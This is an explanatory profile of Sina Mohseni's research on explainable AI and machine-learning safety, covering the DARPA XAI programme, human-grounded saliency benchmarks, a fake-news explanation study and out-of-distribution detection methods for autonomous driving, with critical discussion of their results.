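# Sina Mohseni: research on explainable AI and machine learning safety, from Texas A&M to NVIDIA

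## Mohseni's career and the questions behind it

Sina Mohseni is a computer scientist who has published research on explainable AI and the safety of machine learning, especially in self-driving cars. Mohseni received a doctorate from Texas A&M University in December 2020 and has published while affiliated with NVIDIA, a chip company that also makes hardware and software for autonomous vehicles. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the effort to build AI systems that describe the reasoning behind their predictions to the people who use or build them.

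Both interests start from the fact that nobody writes down the rules a learned model uses to reach its answers. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the answers fit a collection of examples. The finished model may be right nearly all the time and still give its user no way to tell which answers are wrong. Researchers can show the user why the model answered as it did, or build a separate mechanism that warns when an answer looks unreliable. Mohseni's early papers are about explanations, and those from 2019 on move toward warning mechanisms.

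### A doctorate inside a DARPA programme

In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI. Texas A&M won $1.6 million to take part. Eric Ragan, one of the project's leaders and then an assistant professor of visualization at the university, said that "people don't want to blindly accept a computer's recommendations" without knowing where they came from (Bolkan, 2017, *Texas A&M Lands $1.6 Million to Study Algorithmic Decision Making*). Ragan became Mohseni's research advisor.

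DARPA wanted AI systems to be open enough for their users to judge how far to trust them. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the intended user as someone who depends on a system's output and has to act on it. One example is an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious activity in large amounts of video and text, often wrongly, and who must decide what to pass on. Another is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. These users need to know what the system does well and badly and how it is likely to behave next time. The programme's goal was "appropriate trust", meaning that users should neither ignore a good system nor overtrust one, that is, rely on it more than its accuracy warrants.

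The agency also wanted to keep accuracy high, an aim that comes first on DARPA's public page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. But according to Gunning and Aha, the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain. Their graph of this trade-off puts deep learning at the accurate, opaque end and decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) at the other. They call the graph notional, so the trade-off was more an assumption of the programme than something it had measured.

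Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The Texas A&M team, under the computer scientist Xia Hu, used what its members called mimic learning, in which a deep model makes the prediction and a simpler model that imitates it supplies the explanation. The worry is that the explanation describes the simpler model, so it may be wrong about the deep model if the imitation is poor. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues' retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, dates the programme's conception to 2015 and its end to 2021.

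Of the programme's ideas, Mohseni's doctoral research stays closest to those about testing. Gunning and Aha grant that an automatic score for explainability would be convenient, but hold that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation works. The teams were to measure whether users liked the explanations, did their task better, trusted the system when they should, and had an accurate mental model, or understanding of how the system works and when it fails. The experiments would compare the same system with full explanations, partial explanations and none, and would add a conventional system as a control. Without those comparisons, the teams could not tell whether users succeeded because of the explanations or only because the model was good.

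The first paper from this setting, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018), appeared in January 2018. It compares a machine's explanations with the evidence that people pick out for themselves. Mohseni and Ragan both listed Texas A&M as their affiliation and credited the DARPA grant. That November, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2018) posted *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems*, a review of some 200 papers meant to give researchers in machine learning, visualization and human-computer interaction a common plan to work from. Ragan had moved to the University of Florida by the time the journal version appeared in 2020.

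### What it means to explain a prediction

PilotNet, a driving model that Mohseni later used, is a small example of the difficulty. It is a deep neural network, a stack of layers that each do simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. In Mohseni's version, the input is a grayscale camera image of 102 by 364 pixels, or about 37,000 brightness values. Five layers apply small filters across the image, three more combine the results, and the network outputs a single number for the angle of the steering wheel.

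An engineer can print every number inside PilotNet, but doing so does little to explain how it drives. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find the line of code that makes the car follow the lane marking and check whether it is correct. A trained network has no such line, because whatever corresponds to lane-following is spread over thousands of weights that also serve other functions. This is why people call deep networks black boxes.

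Researchers therefore settle for partial explanations. A *global* explanation describes how a model behaves as a whole, while a *local* explanation connects a single input with the prediction it produced. For images, the usual local explanation is a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction.

There are several ways to make such a map. The oldest that Mohseni and Ragan discuss uses calculus. If *S* is the model's score for "cat" and *x* is the brightness of one pixel, the derivative ∂*S*/∂*x* measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and the map shows the size of that derivative for every pixel. LIME works on any classifier because it doesn't look inside the model. It alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. VisualBackProp, which its inventors built with PilotNet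 in mind, averages the filter outputs at each layer, enlarges the deepest average to the size of the layer before it, multiplies the two averages point by point, and repeats until the map is as large as the image. A spot stays bright only if it was active at every layer. Applied to a steering network, VisualBackProp highlighted lane markings, road edges and parked cars, which are roughly the features such a network should use.

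Still, a bright patch over a parked car in a saliency map shows only that the patch mattered. It doesn't show whether the network would steer away from the car, or what it would do if the car were a truck. Different methods can also disagree. Saliency maps therefore need to be checked, and much of Mohseni's early work is about how to do that.

### From explanations to cars

Mohseni's first safety paper, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang, 2019), dates from May 2019. It used saliency maps from a steering network as input to a second network, which was meant to predict how large the steering error would be. The paper connects Mohseni's explainability research to the safety work, since it applies the same tool but gives the maps to a machine instead of a person. All three authors were then in the computer science department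 at Texas A&M, and Zhangyang Wang, the most senior, went on to co-author most of Mohseni's safety papers.

The three authors give two reasons for the work, a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car and the car industry's demand for fail-safe behaviour. That demand takes up much more of the next paper, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, which Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) posted in December 2019, a year before Mohseni's doctorate. The paper lists Mohseni at both Texas A&M and NVIDIA in Santa Clara, California. It lists Mandar Pitale and Vasu Singh at NVIDIA's offices in Santa Clara and Munich, and Wang at Texas A&M.

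Car makers follow safety standards because modern cars depend heavily on electronics, and a fault can kill people who never agreed to the risk. Testing cannot eliminate every fault, so the standards specify how to look for hazards, how far to reduce them, and what evidence to keep. In *Practical Solutions*, Mohseni and colleagues review the car industry's two main safety standards and list where machine learning does not fit them.

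ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. For example, a speed sensor might briefly send a false reading that makes the cruise control accelerate when it should not. Engineers have to identify that hazard in advance, rate its risk, turn it into a safety goal such as "no unintended acceleration", and derive hardware and software requirements from that goal. A typical remedy would be a monitor that detects the bad reading, warns the driver and hands over control. Software development then follows the V-model. Engineers work down one arm of the V, from safety requirements to overall architecture to the design of single units, and then up the other, testing the units separately, then together, then the whole system against the original requirements.

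SOTIF (Safety Of The Intended Functionality) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. The standard is numbered ISO 21448, and at the time of the paper it was still a preliminary document, ISO/PAS 21448. Mohseni and colleagues found that PilotNet's errors grew as the road curved more sharply, perhaps because it had only a front camera and no navigation data. A car steered by such a network could leave its lane on a tight bend even though the camera works and the chip computes exactly what the designers programmed. ISO 26262 does not cover this failure, because no part malfunctioned. SOTIF also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading a book while a driver-assistance system steers. Under SOTIF, developers look for unsafe situations, known and unknown, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable.

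Neither standard fits learned software well. ISO 26262 requires traceability, so that an inspector can follow each requirement into the design that fulfils it. Mohseni and colleagues write that saliency maps don't yet provide this for neural networks. Nobody has shown that interpretability methods give a complete enough account, they say, and in practice designers use them to improve a network and its training, but seldom to support a safety assessment. The concession is notable because Mohseni was in the middle of a dissertation on explainable AI. This limitation also helps to explain the growing interest in detectors, which can be useful even if nobody understands the model they monitor.

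### Inputs unlike the training data

Some of the situations SOTIF covers involve an out-of-distribution (OOD) sample, or outlier, which is an input unlike anything in the training data. For example, a model trained on European road signs may receive an image of a sign from another continent, or a classifier of skin conditions may receive a photograph of a shoe.

The natural hope is that the model will be unsure in such cases. The way classifiers report confidence works against that hope. A classifier with *K* categories computes a score *z* for each one and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

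*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*_K))

The model's probabilities always add up to one across the categories in its training set. That leaves no probability for "none of these", so the model has to classify the shoe as a skin condition.

A network sometimes gives every condition roughly equal probability when an input is unfamiliar, but nothing guarantees this. In a 2019 result that Mohseni and colleagues cite, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed that a very common type of network can approach complete certainty as an input moves away from everything in its training data. These networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where each score has the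 form *a*ₖα + *b*ₖ. The category with the largest slope *a*ₖ then pulls further and further ahead, and its softmax probability approaches 100%. Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so no camera image ever reaches this limit, and the proof doesn't establish how often ordinary outliers cause problems. But it does mean that high confidence can't be treated as evidence that an input is familiar.

Mohseni began working on the problem with NVIDIA colleagues before he finished at Texas A&M. *XOOD* (2022), a later paper on outlier detection, cites work on the problem by Mohseni, Pitale, Wang and Jay Yadawa, who also worked at NVIDIA.

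### The dissertation and the NVIDIA papers

Mohseni's dissertation, *A Multidisciplinary Design and Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Systems* (2020), is entirely about explanations. It combines the framework from the survey with studies of how people use explanations, including work on a fake-news detector that the DARPA team at Texas A&M had built. Xia Hu chaired the committee, and Frank Shipman and Shuiwang Ji were members. Ragan, by then at Florida, was co-chair and research advisor, and Mohseni's thanks to "my advisor" refer to Ragan. The National Science Foundation and DARPA's XAI programme paid for Mohseni's graduate study.

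After the doctorate, Mohseni's published work shifted almost entirely to dependability. In June 2021, Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021) posted *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which describes a way to train a network to distinguish outliers from normal inputs without showing it any outliers. The first version of *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* appeared the same month. In it, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) sort about 300 papers by the engineering safety strategy they could serve. In the March 2022 revision, Mohseni's only address is NVIDIA in Santa Clara, and Wang has moved to the University of Texas at Austin.

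NVIDIA also patented an outlier detection method that closely resembles the one in the June 2021 paper. The patent is titled *Techniques for identification of out-of-distribution input data in neural networks*. Patent Leaderboard's *Sina Mohseni*, an inventor profile with data up to September 2025, lists the same three people as its inventors, dates the grant to 7 May 2024, and shows no other patent by Mohseni. The public record ends with this patent and gives no job title for Mohseni at NVIDIA. The grant date does not show where Mohseni was working at the time.

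## How to design explanations and test them on people

Researchers who test explanations can disagree about what counts as a good result. Machine learning researchers tend to compute a measure, such as how closely an explanation follows the model it describes. Human-computer interaction researchers usually ask users whether they trust and understand a system, while visual analytics researchers, who build interactive charts for analysts, often watch a few experts at work. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Mohseni and colleagues wrote their survey to fit the tests into a single plan, and Mohseni's dissertation applies the plan to a fake-news detector.

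### The framework

The survey began with 40 papers, which the three authors coded on ten attributes, including the type of data, the intended user and the evaluation measure. They found 80 more by tracing related work, then added another 80 from conferences and journals to balance the categories. The stated total is 226, although these steps add up to 200. Because the last 80 were chosen for balance, the collection shows which methods researchers use but is a poor guide to how common each one is.

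Mohseni and his co-authors sort users into three groups. *AI novices* use AI products without knowing much about machine learning. They may want to know how a system works, whether to rely on it, whether it is biased and what it does with their data. *Data experts*, such as cybersecurity analysts, use machine learning in their work and need to inspect and tune models. *AI experts* build the models and want to see what they have learned and debug them. The groups overlap, and the researchers call the split mainly a convenience.

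They put the evaluation measures under five headings:

- Mental model: can users describe how the system works, or predict its outputs and failures?
- Usefulness and satisfaction: do users like the explanations, and how much time do they cost?
- Trust and reliance: how accurate do users think the system is, and how often do they follow it?
- Task performance: do people do their job better with it?
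- Computational measures: does the explanation match the model, according to a calculation that needs no users?

Mohseni and his coauthors write that using one measure for several goals is a common mistake. Trust is a risky measure of understanding, because even an empty explanation can make people trust a system more. They cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which randomly generated explanations raised trust in a food recommender, compared with no explanation. They therefore suggest giving the control group empty, or "placebic", explanations.

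The framework has three nested layers: the whole system and its purpose on the outside, the interface in the middle, and the algorithm that produces the explanations at the center. Designers work from the outer layer inwards and then test from the center outwards, a bit like the V-model in car software. The seven guidelines appear here in the order a team would use them, with what the fake-news team did at each step.

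| Layer | Guideline | In the fake-news project |
|---|---|---|
| System | 1. Determine the system's goals | Help ordinary newsreaders understand the detector and rely on it |
| System | 2. Decide what to explain | How much the headline, articles and sources contributed to each prediction |
| Interface | 4. Decide how to explain | Coloured keywords and small charts, after trials of three mock-ups |
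| Algorithm | 6. Design the interpretability technique | Four models with different explanations, minus the weakest signals |
| Algorithm | 7. Evaluate the model's trustworthiness | A review of explanations, which led the team to remove mislabelled stories |
| Interface | 5. Evaluate the explanations' usefulness | Small studies in which each person tried several designs |
| System | 3. Evaluate the system's outcomes | Online experiments on performance, mental models and trust |

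Testing starts at the innermost layer because if the algorithm's explanations misrepresent what the model did, user studies in the outer layers will measure people's reactions to inaccurate explanations. Tests of the outer layers can also expose faults in the inner ones. In the fake-news project, a study of users' mental models revealed that the detector was usually more confident about fake stories than true ones, which the team traced to unbalanced training data. Mohseni describes a similar case in which early user tests of another group's system, built to answer questions about cooking videos, showed that it could identify no food except carrots.

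The evidence that the framework helps is thin. Mohseni and colleagues built the lessons of the fake-news project into the guidelines, so the project isn't an independent test of them, and no comparison team worked without the framework. The researchers accept that further case studies will have to prove its value.

### The fake-news assistant

The team trained its detector on 4,638 headlines with verdicts from the fact-checking site Snopes, along with about 30,600 related articles from Google searches. They gave each article the same label as the headline it related to, which is a rough shortcut because an article debunking a hoax would be labeled fake.

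The detector averaged the predictions of four models and was right 73.65% of the time, slightly less often than the best single model (76.04%). The team used four models because they could supply different kinds of explanation. Two highlighted keywords according to their attention weights, which set how heavily a network counts each word. Another ranked the related articles and picked out three important sentences from each. The fourth, a mimic model, estimated how much the headline, the articles and their sources had each mattered.

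In the experiment, participants saw one headline at a time with related articles beneath it, and could share the story, report it as fake or skip it. Half of the stories in the feed were true. Everyone had to share 12 stories that they believed, and towards the end they also had to guess the assistant's verdict on four stories before seeing it. Mohseni recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and dropped 19 who had rushed or barely interacted with the system. The remaining 201 spent 32 minutes on the stories on average. Each person used one of five versions:

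- no AI help
- the assistant's prediction and confidence, without explanations
- the prediction plus keyword heat maps
- the prediction plus importance scores for articles and sources
- the prediction plus both kinds of explanation

In the group that saw both kinds of explanation, 75.05% of the stories people shared were true, compared with 68.4% in the group with no AI. That difference is right at the usual cut-off for statistical significance (*p* = 0.050). The group with both kinds of explanation did not do significantly better than the group that saw only predictions. So the assistant may have helped, but there is no good evidence that the explanations added to its effect.

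Explanations didn't help people predict the assistant's verdicts either. The group with both explanations guessed correctly 62.2% of the time and the keyword group 54.65%, compared with about 50% by chance. Neither figure differed significantly from that of the group without explanations. The keyword group also spent significantly longer on each story than people who saw only predictions.

Participants who saw keyword explanations learned what sort of thing the assistant looked at, but they could barely predict what it would conclude. In written descriptions of how it reasoned, 63.5% of them mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of those who saw no explanations. One participant in the study recalled feeling sure of how the assistant worked, then matching only one of its four verdicts.

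People who predicted the assistant well tended to share more true stories (*r* = 0.305). Mohseni suggests that a better mental model let them avoid the assistant's mistakes. That could be right, but careful readers might simply do well at both tasks.

### Did the explanations prevent overtrust?

Participants who saw the keyword heat maps agreed with the assistant's predictions 51% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other three groups that had an assistant. They also estimated its accuracy at 45.55% on average, compared with 58.7% among people who saw article and source scores and 53.05% among those without explanations. Only the difference between the heat map and score groups was significant, so none of the explanations reliably raised perceived accuracy above the level without them.

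Mohseni counts the keyword group's distrust as a success, because the heat maps let people see that the detector relied on single words, which is a good reason to distrust it. The title of the paper version, *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), reflects this interpretation.

The results don't fit that interpretation well. The predictions in the experiment were about 75% accurate, and every group with an assistant, including the one without explanations, underestimated that on average. The heat maps moved people's estimates further from the true figure. A detector built on keywords might fail badly on next year's news, which would justify the suspicion, but the experiment didn't test that. Mohseni also doesn't report how many true stories the keyword group shared, which would show whether their distrust helped them or led them to ignore good advice.

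Trust also changed during the task. Mohseni asked participants for an accuracy rating a third of the way through, at two thirds and at the end, then grouped them by how their ratings changed. Trust most often rose and then fell (36.3%). It rose throughout for 23.6%, fell throughout for 21.0%, stayed the same for 10.8%, and fell and then recovered for 8.3%. Random answers would produce as many dips as peaks, so the imbalance suggests that the difference is not just noise. Changes in trust also depended on the type of explanation, with trust rising and then falling for 61.7% of the keyword group. Asking that group only once, two thirds of the way through, would have measured most of them when their trust was highest.

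Participants' behavior was harder to link to explanations. Mohseni measured reliance by combining how often participants opened the assistant's predictions with how often they agreed with them. In the largest group (42.3%), reliance again rose and then fell, but reliance patterns had no significant connection with the type of explanation, and a person's trust pattern did not predict their reliance pattern. Mohseni suspects a delay between using a system and forming an opinion of it. Noise may also contribute, since each person gave only three ratings.

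Later reviews support the result on performance more than any simple claim about trust. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This average can hide explanations that lower trust, as they did in Mohseni's keyword group. The correlation also concerns how much people trusted a system, so it doesn't show whether they trusted it when they should have.

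### Scoring saliency maps against human attention

User studies are slow, and a team has to run a new one whenever the model changes. Mohseni and Ragan designed a benchmark, first posted in 2018, to collect human judgements once and reuse them. By the time of Mohseni's dissertation, it covered 1,100 images and 400 texts from four public datasets.

Ten people annotated each item. For an image, they drew around the areas that best explained the label, such as "cat". For a film review, they selected the words that made it positive or negative. Overlaying the ten answers gives a heat map that is brighter where more people chose the same spot. For images, Mohseni then removed anything outside the object's exact outline to correct for imprecise drawing.

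To score a saliency map, a program scales both maps to run from 0 to 1 and compares them pixel by pixel. If *s*ᵢ is the model's value at pixel *i*, *h*ᵢ is the human value and there are *N* pixels, then:

score = 1 − (|*s*₁ − *h*₁| + … + |*s*_N − *h*_N|) / *N*

Older evaluations compared saliency maps with a single-layer mask, in which every pixel of a cat, for example, counts as 1 and everything else as 0, so the tail matters as much as the face. Annotators favoured faces when they marked animals, so a map that concentrates on the face is penalised less under the human-attention mask. The score also avoids the arbitrary brightness cut-off that some older methods use to turn the saliency map into a black-and-white shape before scoring it.

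Mohseni tried both masks on 100 pictures of cats and dogs, using saliency maps from Grad-CAM, a method that produces smooth heat maps from a network's internal activity. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.896) but significantly different. The difference came entirely from pixels inside the animal, because both masks give the background a value of zero.

Another 200 people rated the same saliency maps from 1 to 10. None of them gave any map less than 3, even when it scored below 0.3 against both masks. Many of these low-scoring maps marked only one of several animals in the picture. Raters also treated Grad-CAM differently from LIME, whose maps look blocky, even when their benchmark scores were similar. They penalized maps more for missing part of the animal than for including background. This last bias is worrying for safety, because a highlighted background may be the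 only visible sign that a network relies on it.

Mohseni concludes from these results that the human-attention mask is the most accurate of the three standards. The experiments show only that the standards disagree, because there was no fourth standard to judge them against. The dissertation also reports the correlations between ratings and masks as negative in one place and positive in another, so they don't show whether the new mask matches people's ratings better than the old one.

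### Plausible and faithful explanations

A bigger problem is that an explanation can look sensible to people and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a network recognises cows by the grass around them. A faithful saliency map would mark the grass and get a bad score, because the annotators marked the cow. A broken method that always outlined the most prominent object would score well and hide the network's mistake.

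Some real methods behave a little like the broken one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and drew the saliency maps again. With some popular methods, the maps hardly changed, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned, however reasonable they looked. Grad-CAM passed the test, which is somewhat reassuring about Mohseni's experiments, although passing rules out only one way a method can be unfaithful.

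Mohseni answers the objection by narrowing the benchmark's purpose. The dissertation states that the benchmark does not measure fidelity, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model, and that it assumes a faithful method. Guideline 7 likewise treats the fidelity of the explanation and the trustworthiness of the model as separate checks. Mohseni and colleagues leave fidelity to computation because people prefer simple explanations, so relying on human judgement may reward persuasive explanations over transparent ones.

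On these terms the cow example is no longer an objection, because if the map is known to be faithful, a low score correctly indicates that the network is relying on the wrong evidence. But this makes the benchmark less useful on its own, since an engineer can't tell from a low score whether the network or the saliency method is at fault. This use is also narrower than the original proposal, in which Mohseni and Ragan offered the benchmark as a way to evaluate the quality of explanations. And a network might use real evidence that people overlook, in which case even a faithful map would wrongly get a low score.

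The fake-news study also has a fidelity problem. The keyword group saw explanations from two of the four models, while the assistant's verdict came from all four, and the team had filtered out weak signals to keep the display simple. The system did not rely only on keywords, yet Mohseni says these participants lost trust when they found that it did. Their distrust may have been a sensible reaction to an incomplete explanation. Misleading explanations can also increase trust, and did so significantly in work by Lakkaraju and colleagues that Mohseni cites.

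## Detecting when a model is likely to be wrong

In Mohseni's user studies, people who saw a model's explanations often misjudged the model. A detector is a program that automates part of this judgment by scoring each input. A high score means that the model's answer is probably unreliable. Between 2019 and 2021, Mohseni and several co-authors published three ways to build a detector.

The 2019 method tries to predict the size of a steering error, whatever its cause, while the methods from 2020 and 2021 detect only unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs. An OOD detector might well miss PilotNet's poor steering on sharp bends, because sharp bends are common on roads.

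### Predicting steering errors from saliency maps

Mohseni and colleagues trained their copy of PilotNet on 54,000 frames from one front camera. They made a saliency map for each frame, then trained a second network of the same design to predict, from the map alone, how far off PilotNet's steering angle would be. The map holds some information about what PilotNet responded to, which the camera image lacks. If PilotNet tends to steer badly when its map is bright over a shadow, for instance, the second network can learn that pattern. The map doesn't have to make sense to a person, but it does have to depend on what PilotNet has learned, and some saliency methods produce maps that don't.

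A good steering model makes few large errors for the second network to learn from, so the researchers used a weakly trained PilotNet to produce the saliency maps. They also had to start the second network from PilotNet's image filters, perhaps because saliency maps contain less information than photographs.

For the test, they called a frame unsafe if PilotNet's steering was off by more than five degrees, and measured how many unsafe frames the second network detected. For comparison, they trained another version on ordinary camera images.

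| Steering wheel angle | Caught using saliency maps | Caught using camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

Saliency maps helped a lot on straight roads and gentle curves, but not at all in the sharpest turns. Mohseni and colleagues call these results preliminary and give no false-alarm rate, which makes the percentages hard to interpret.

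Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 frames are unsafe. A predictor that catches 42 of them and raises 18 false alarms is useful, because 70% of its warnings are right. If it raised 378 false alarms instead, it would be no better than flagging 42% of all frames at random. The table would show 42% in either case. The camera-image version, which scored 18%, could be better than the version that scored 42% if it rarely raised a false alarm.

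On average, the second network estimated the size of the steering error more accurately from saliency maps than from camera images. This result is more reassuring, because a network that predicted large errors everywhere would probably have done worse on that measure.

The paper's main point of comparison, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018), handles false alarms better. Hecker and colleagues trained a network to warn of failures up to two seconds ahead and fixed in advance how much of the time a human would drive, so every unnecessary warning used up some of that time. With the human driving 25% of the time, their predictor's safety gain over a system that handed over control at regular intervals was 153.7% when a failure meant an error of ten degrees or 5 km/h, but only 19.0% with a stricter limit of five degrees or 2 km/h. They suspect that noise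 in the recorded driving matters more when the limit is so tight. Mohseni and colleagues used the same five-degree threshold, so their task may have been particularly hard.

### Adding reject classes to a classifier

A softmax classifier assigns every input to one of its categories, even when none fits. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) added extra categories, which they call reject classes, for inputs that fit none of the ordinary ones. They used five reject classes for a classifier with ten ordinary categories and ten for one with a hundred.

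Training has two steps. The network first learns its ordinary categories from labelled images in the usual way. It then trains on batches that mix those images with five times as many unlabelled outliers, and the quantity to minimise is

*L* = *L*_in + *λL*_out

*L*_in is the classification error on normal images, which stays in the sum so that the network doesn't lose accuracy on its original task. *L*_out is the error on outliers, and the weight *λ* was 5 in every experiment.

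Computing *L*_out requires a label for each outlier. The outliers are unlabelled, so the training program generates the labels itself, which is why the researchers call the method self-supervised. If the network puts an outlier in one of the reject classes, that class becomes the label, but if it puts the outlier in an ordinary class, the program picks a reject class at random. After training, the outlier score is the sum of the probabilities of all the reject classes, and the classifier's answer is still the most probable ordinary class.

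The team tested the method on four standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories, such as planes and trucks) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred categories). The training outliers were handwritten letters for MNIST and pictures from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection for the other three. The test outliers came from different datasets than the training outliers.

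The figures below are AUROC, the chance that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random normal image, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Each is an average over three test sets for MNIST and five for the others. The baseline treats low softmax confidence as a sign of an outlier. Outlier exposure, the closest competing method, also uses outliers in training, but it trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the ordinary categories when given one.

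| Normal images | Baseline | Outlier exposure | Reject classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.46 | 99.10 | 99.97 |
| SVHN | 98.47 | 99.60 | 99.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.73 | 95.93 | 97.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.97 | 81.36 | 88.25 |

The reject classes did worse than their average when the normal images came from CIFAR-100 and the outliers from CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs of different things. They scored 77.70, against 77.53 for outlier exposure and 75.33 for the baseline. Catching 95% of those outliers would have meant also rejecting 57.79% of the normal images.

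Mohseni and colleagues stress that their reject-class method doesn't need a sample of the outliers it will face. They compared it with ODIN and Mahalanobis, two detectors tuned on such samples. When the test outliers came from a mix of five datasets, those detectors' scores on CIFAR-100 fell by 14.07 and 25.84 points, while the reject-class score fell by less than half a point.

The choice of training outliers still matters a great deal. When pictures from ImageNet, another large collection, replaced those from Tiny Images, the CIFAR-10 average fell from 97.37 to 90.40, not far above the baseline. Blending the ImageNet pictures with normal images raised it only to 91.72. Tiny Images probably worked better because both CIFAR datasets are subsets of it, so the training outliers came from the same source as the normal images and taught the network where the boundary between them lies. The researchers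 suggest that a developer could collect suitable outliers along with the normal training data. That sounds feasible for a car company with a fleet of cameras, but the collection would contain only the kinds of outlier that the fleet encountered.

It is also unclear how much having several reject classes helps the method. On CIFAR-10, the team tried every number from one to ten and a few up to fifty, and the score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was 5.40 points, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the effect as mild.

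### Learning from altered copies of normal images

*Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* replaces training outliers with extra tasks on altered copies of the network's normal images. These tasks force the network to learn more about what normal images look like.

In one alteration, a program rotates each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network must predict the angle. Because the program sets the angle, nobody has to label it by hand. To predict it, the network must learn details that it could ignore when telling horses from ships, such as the position of a horse's legs. A second task is to predict the ordinary category of the altered image, so that a horse lying on its side is still classified as a horse. The other alterations are shifting, blurring, sharpening, adding noise, distorting colours and cutting out a piece.

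All the exercises share one network, with a small separate output stage for each. Training minimises a combined loss:

*L*_total = *L*_main + *L*_ssl + *L*_sup

*L*_main is the error in classifying ordinary images. *L*_ssl is the error in guessing how the program altered them, and *L*_sup is the error in classifying the altered copies. The last two are weighted averages over the *N* alterations in use. If *ℓ*ₙ is the error in guessing the setting of alteration *n*, then

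*L*_ssl = (*λ*₁*ℓ*₁ + … + *λ*_N*ℓ*_N) / *N*

and *L*_sup has the same form with its own weights. To score a new image, the detector combines the category probabilities from all the classifying stages and measures how far the result is from giving every category an equal chance. The closer it is to equal, the more suspicious the image. The detector therefore still relies on the network's confidence, which can be badly misplaced, but it pools answers to several versions of the image.

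Earlier researchers had picked the alterations by hand. Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa found that the best choice depends on the normal images, and automated it in two steps:

1. A search program tries different sets of alterations, trains a network briefly with each, and keeps the set that gives the lowest classification error on normal images held back from training.
2. With the set fixed, the weights *λ* become adjustable too. After each training step, the program nudges them in the direction that reduces the error on the held-back images.

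Neither step uses outliers. The researchers assumed that whatever helps a network classify normal images will also help it notice abnormal ones. One experiment, with CIFAR-10 as the normal images and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, supports this. Using all seven alterations with equal weights gave an AUROC of 90.36. Adjusting only the weights raised it to 91.72, choosing only which alterations to use raised it to 92.90, and doing both raised it to 93.12. Letting the search use real outliers as well added only 0.12 points.

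The next table compares the finished method with the best earlier one, an ensemble version of a detector called CSI. Each score is an average over six sets of outliers. ImageNet-30 contains larger photographs in thirty categories.

| Normal images | Alterations chosen | CSI ensemble | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | colour, rotation, sharpening | 94.37 | 95.67 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | blur, colour, shift, sharpening | 79.98 | 84.35 | 4.37 |
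| ImageNet-30 | noise, rotation, sharpening | 95.67 | 96.69 | 1.02 |

Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2022), in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a conference version of the work, report the same averages.

Rotation was among the most useful alterations for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 and among the least useful for CIFAR-100. The researchers did not test why. A plausible explanation is that a network learns from rotation only if the objects have a usual way up, as planes, ships and horses do, and that CIFAR-100 has more objects that don't. An apple or a plate photographed from above looks much the same after a quarter turn, so the network can't reliably tell whether the image was rotated. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an independent comparison of about 40 detection methods, shows the same split for an older method based on predicting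 rotations. Against outliers similar to the normal images, that method beat the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 (92.68 to 88.03) but lost to it on CIFAR-100 (76.43 to 80.27).

The large gain on CIFAR-100 is uneven. The new method did much better than the CSI ensemble on two of the six outlier sets and somewhat better on a third, but slightly worse on the other three. One of the big improvements was on CIFAR-10 images, the outliers that the reject classes had failed on. The score there rose from 78.44 to 91.56. Most of that gain seems to come from classifying the altered copies, because a version trained only to guess the alterations scored 79.25.

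Training without outliers matters because nobody can collect a representative sample of what a car will meet over its lifetime. A detector trained on example outliers may learn to recognize only those examples, as the drop with ImageNet pictures suggests. On CIFAR-10, however, outlier exposure had a slightly better average than shifting transformation learning (96.24 to 95.67), though it did a little worse on the similar-looking CIFAR-100 images.

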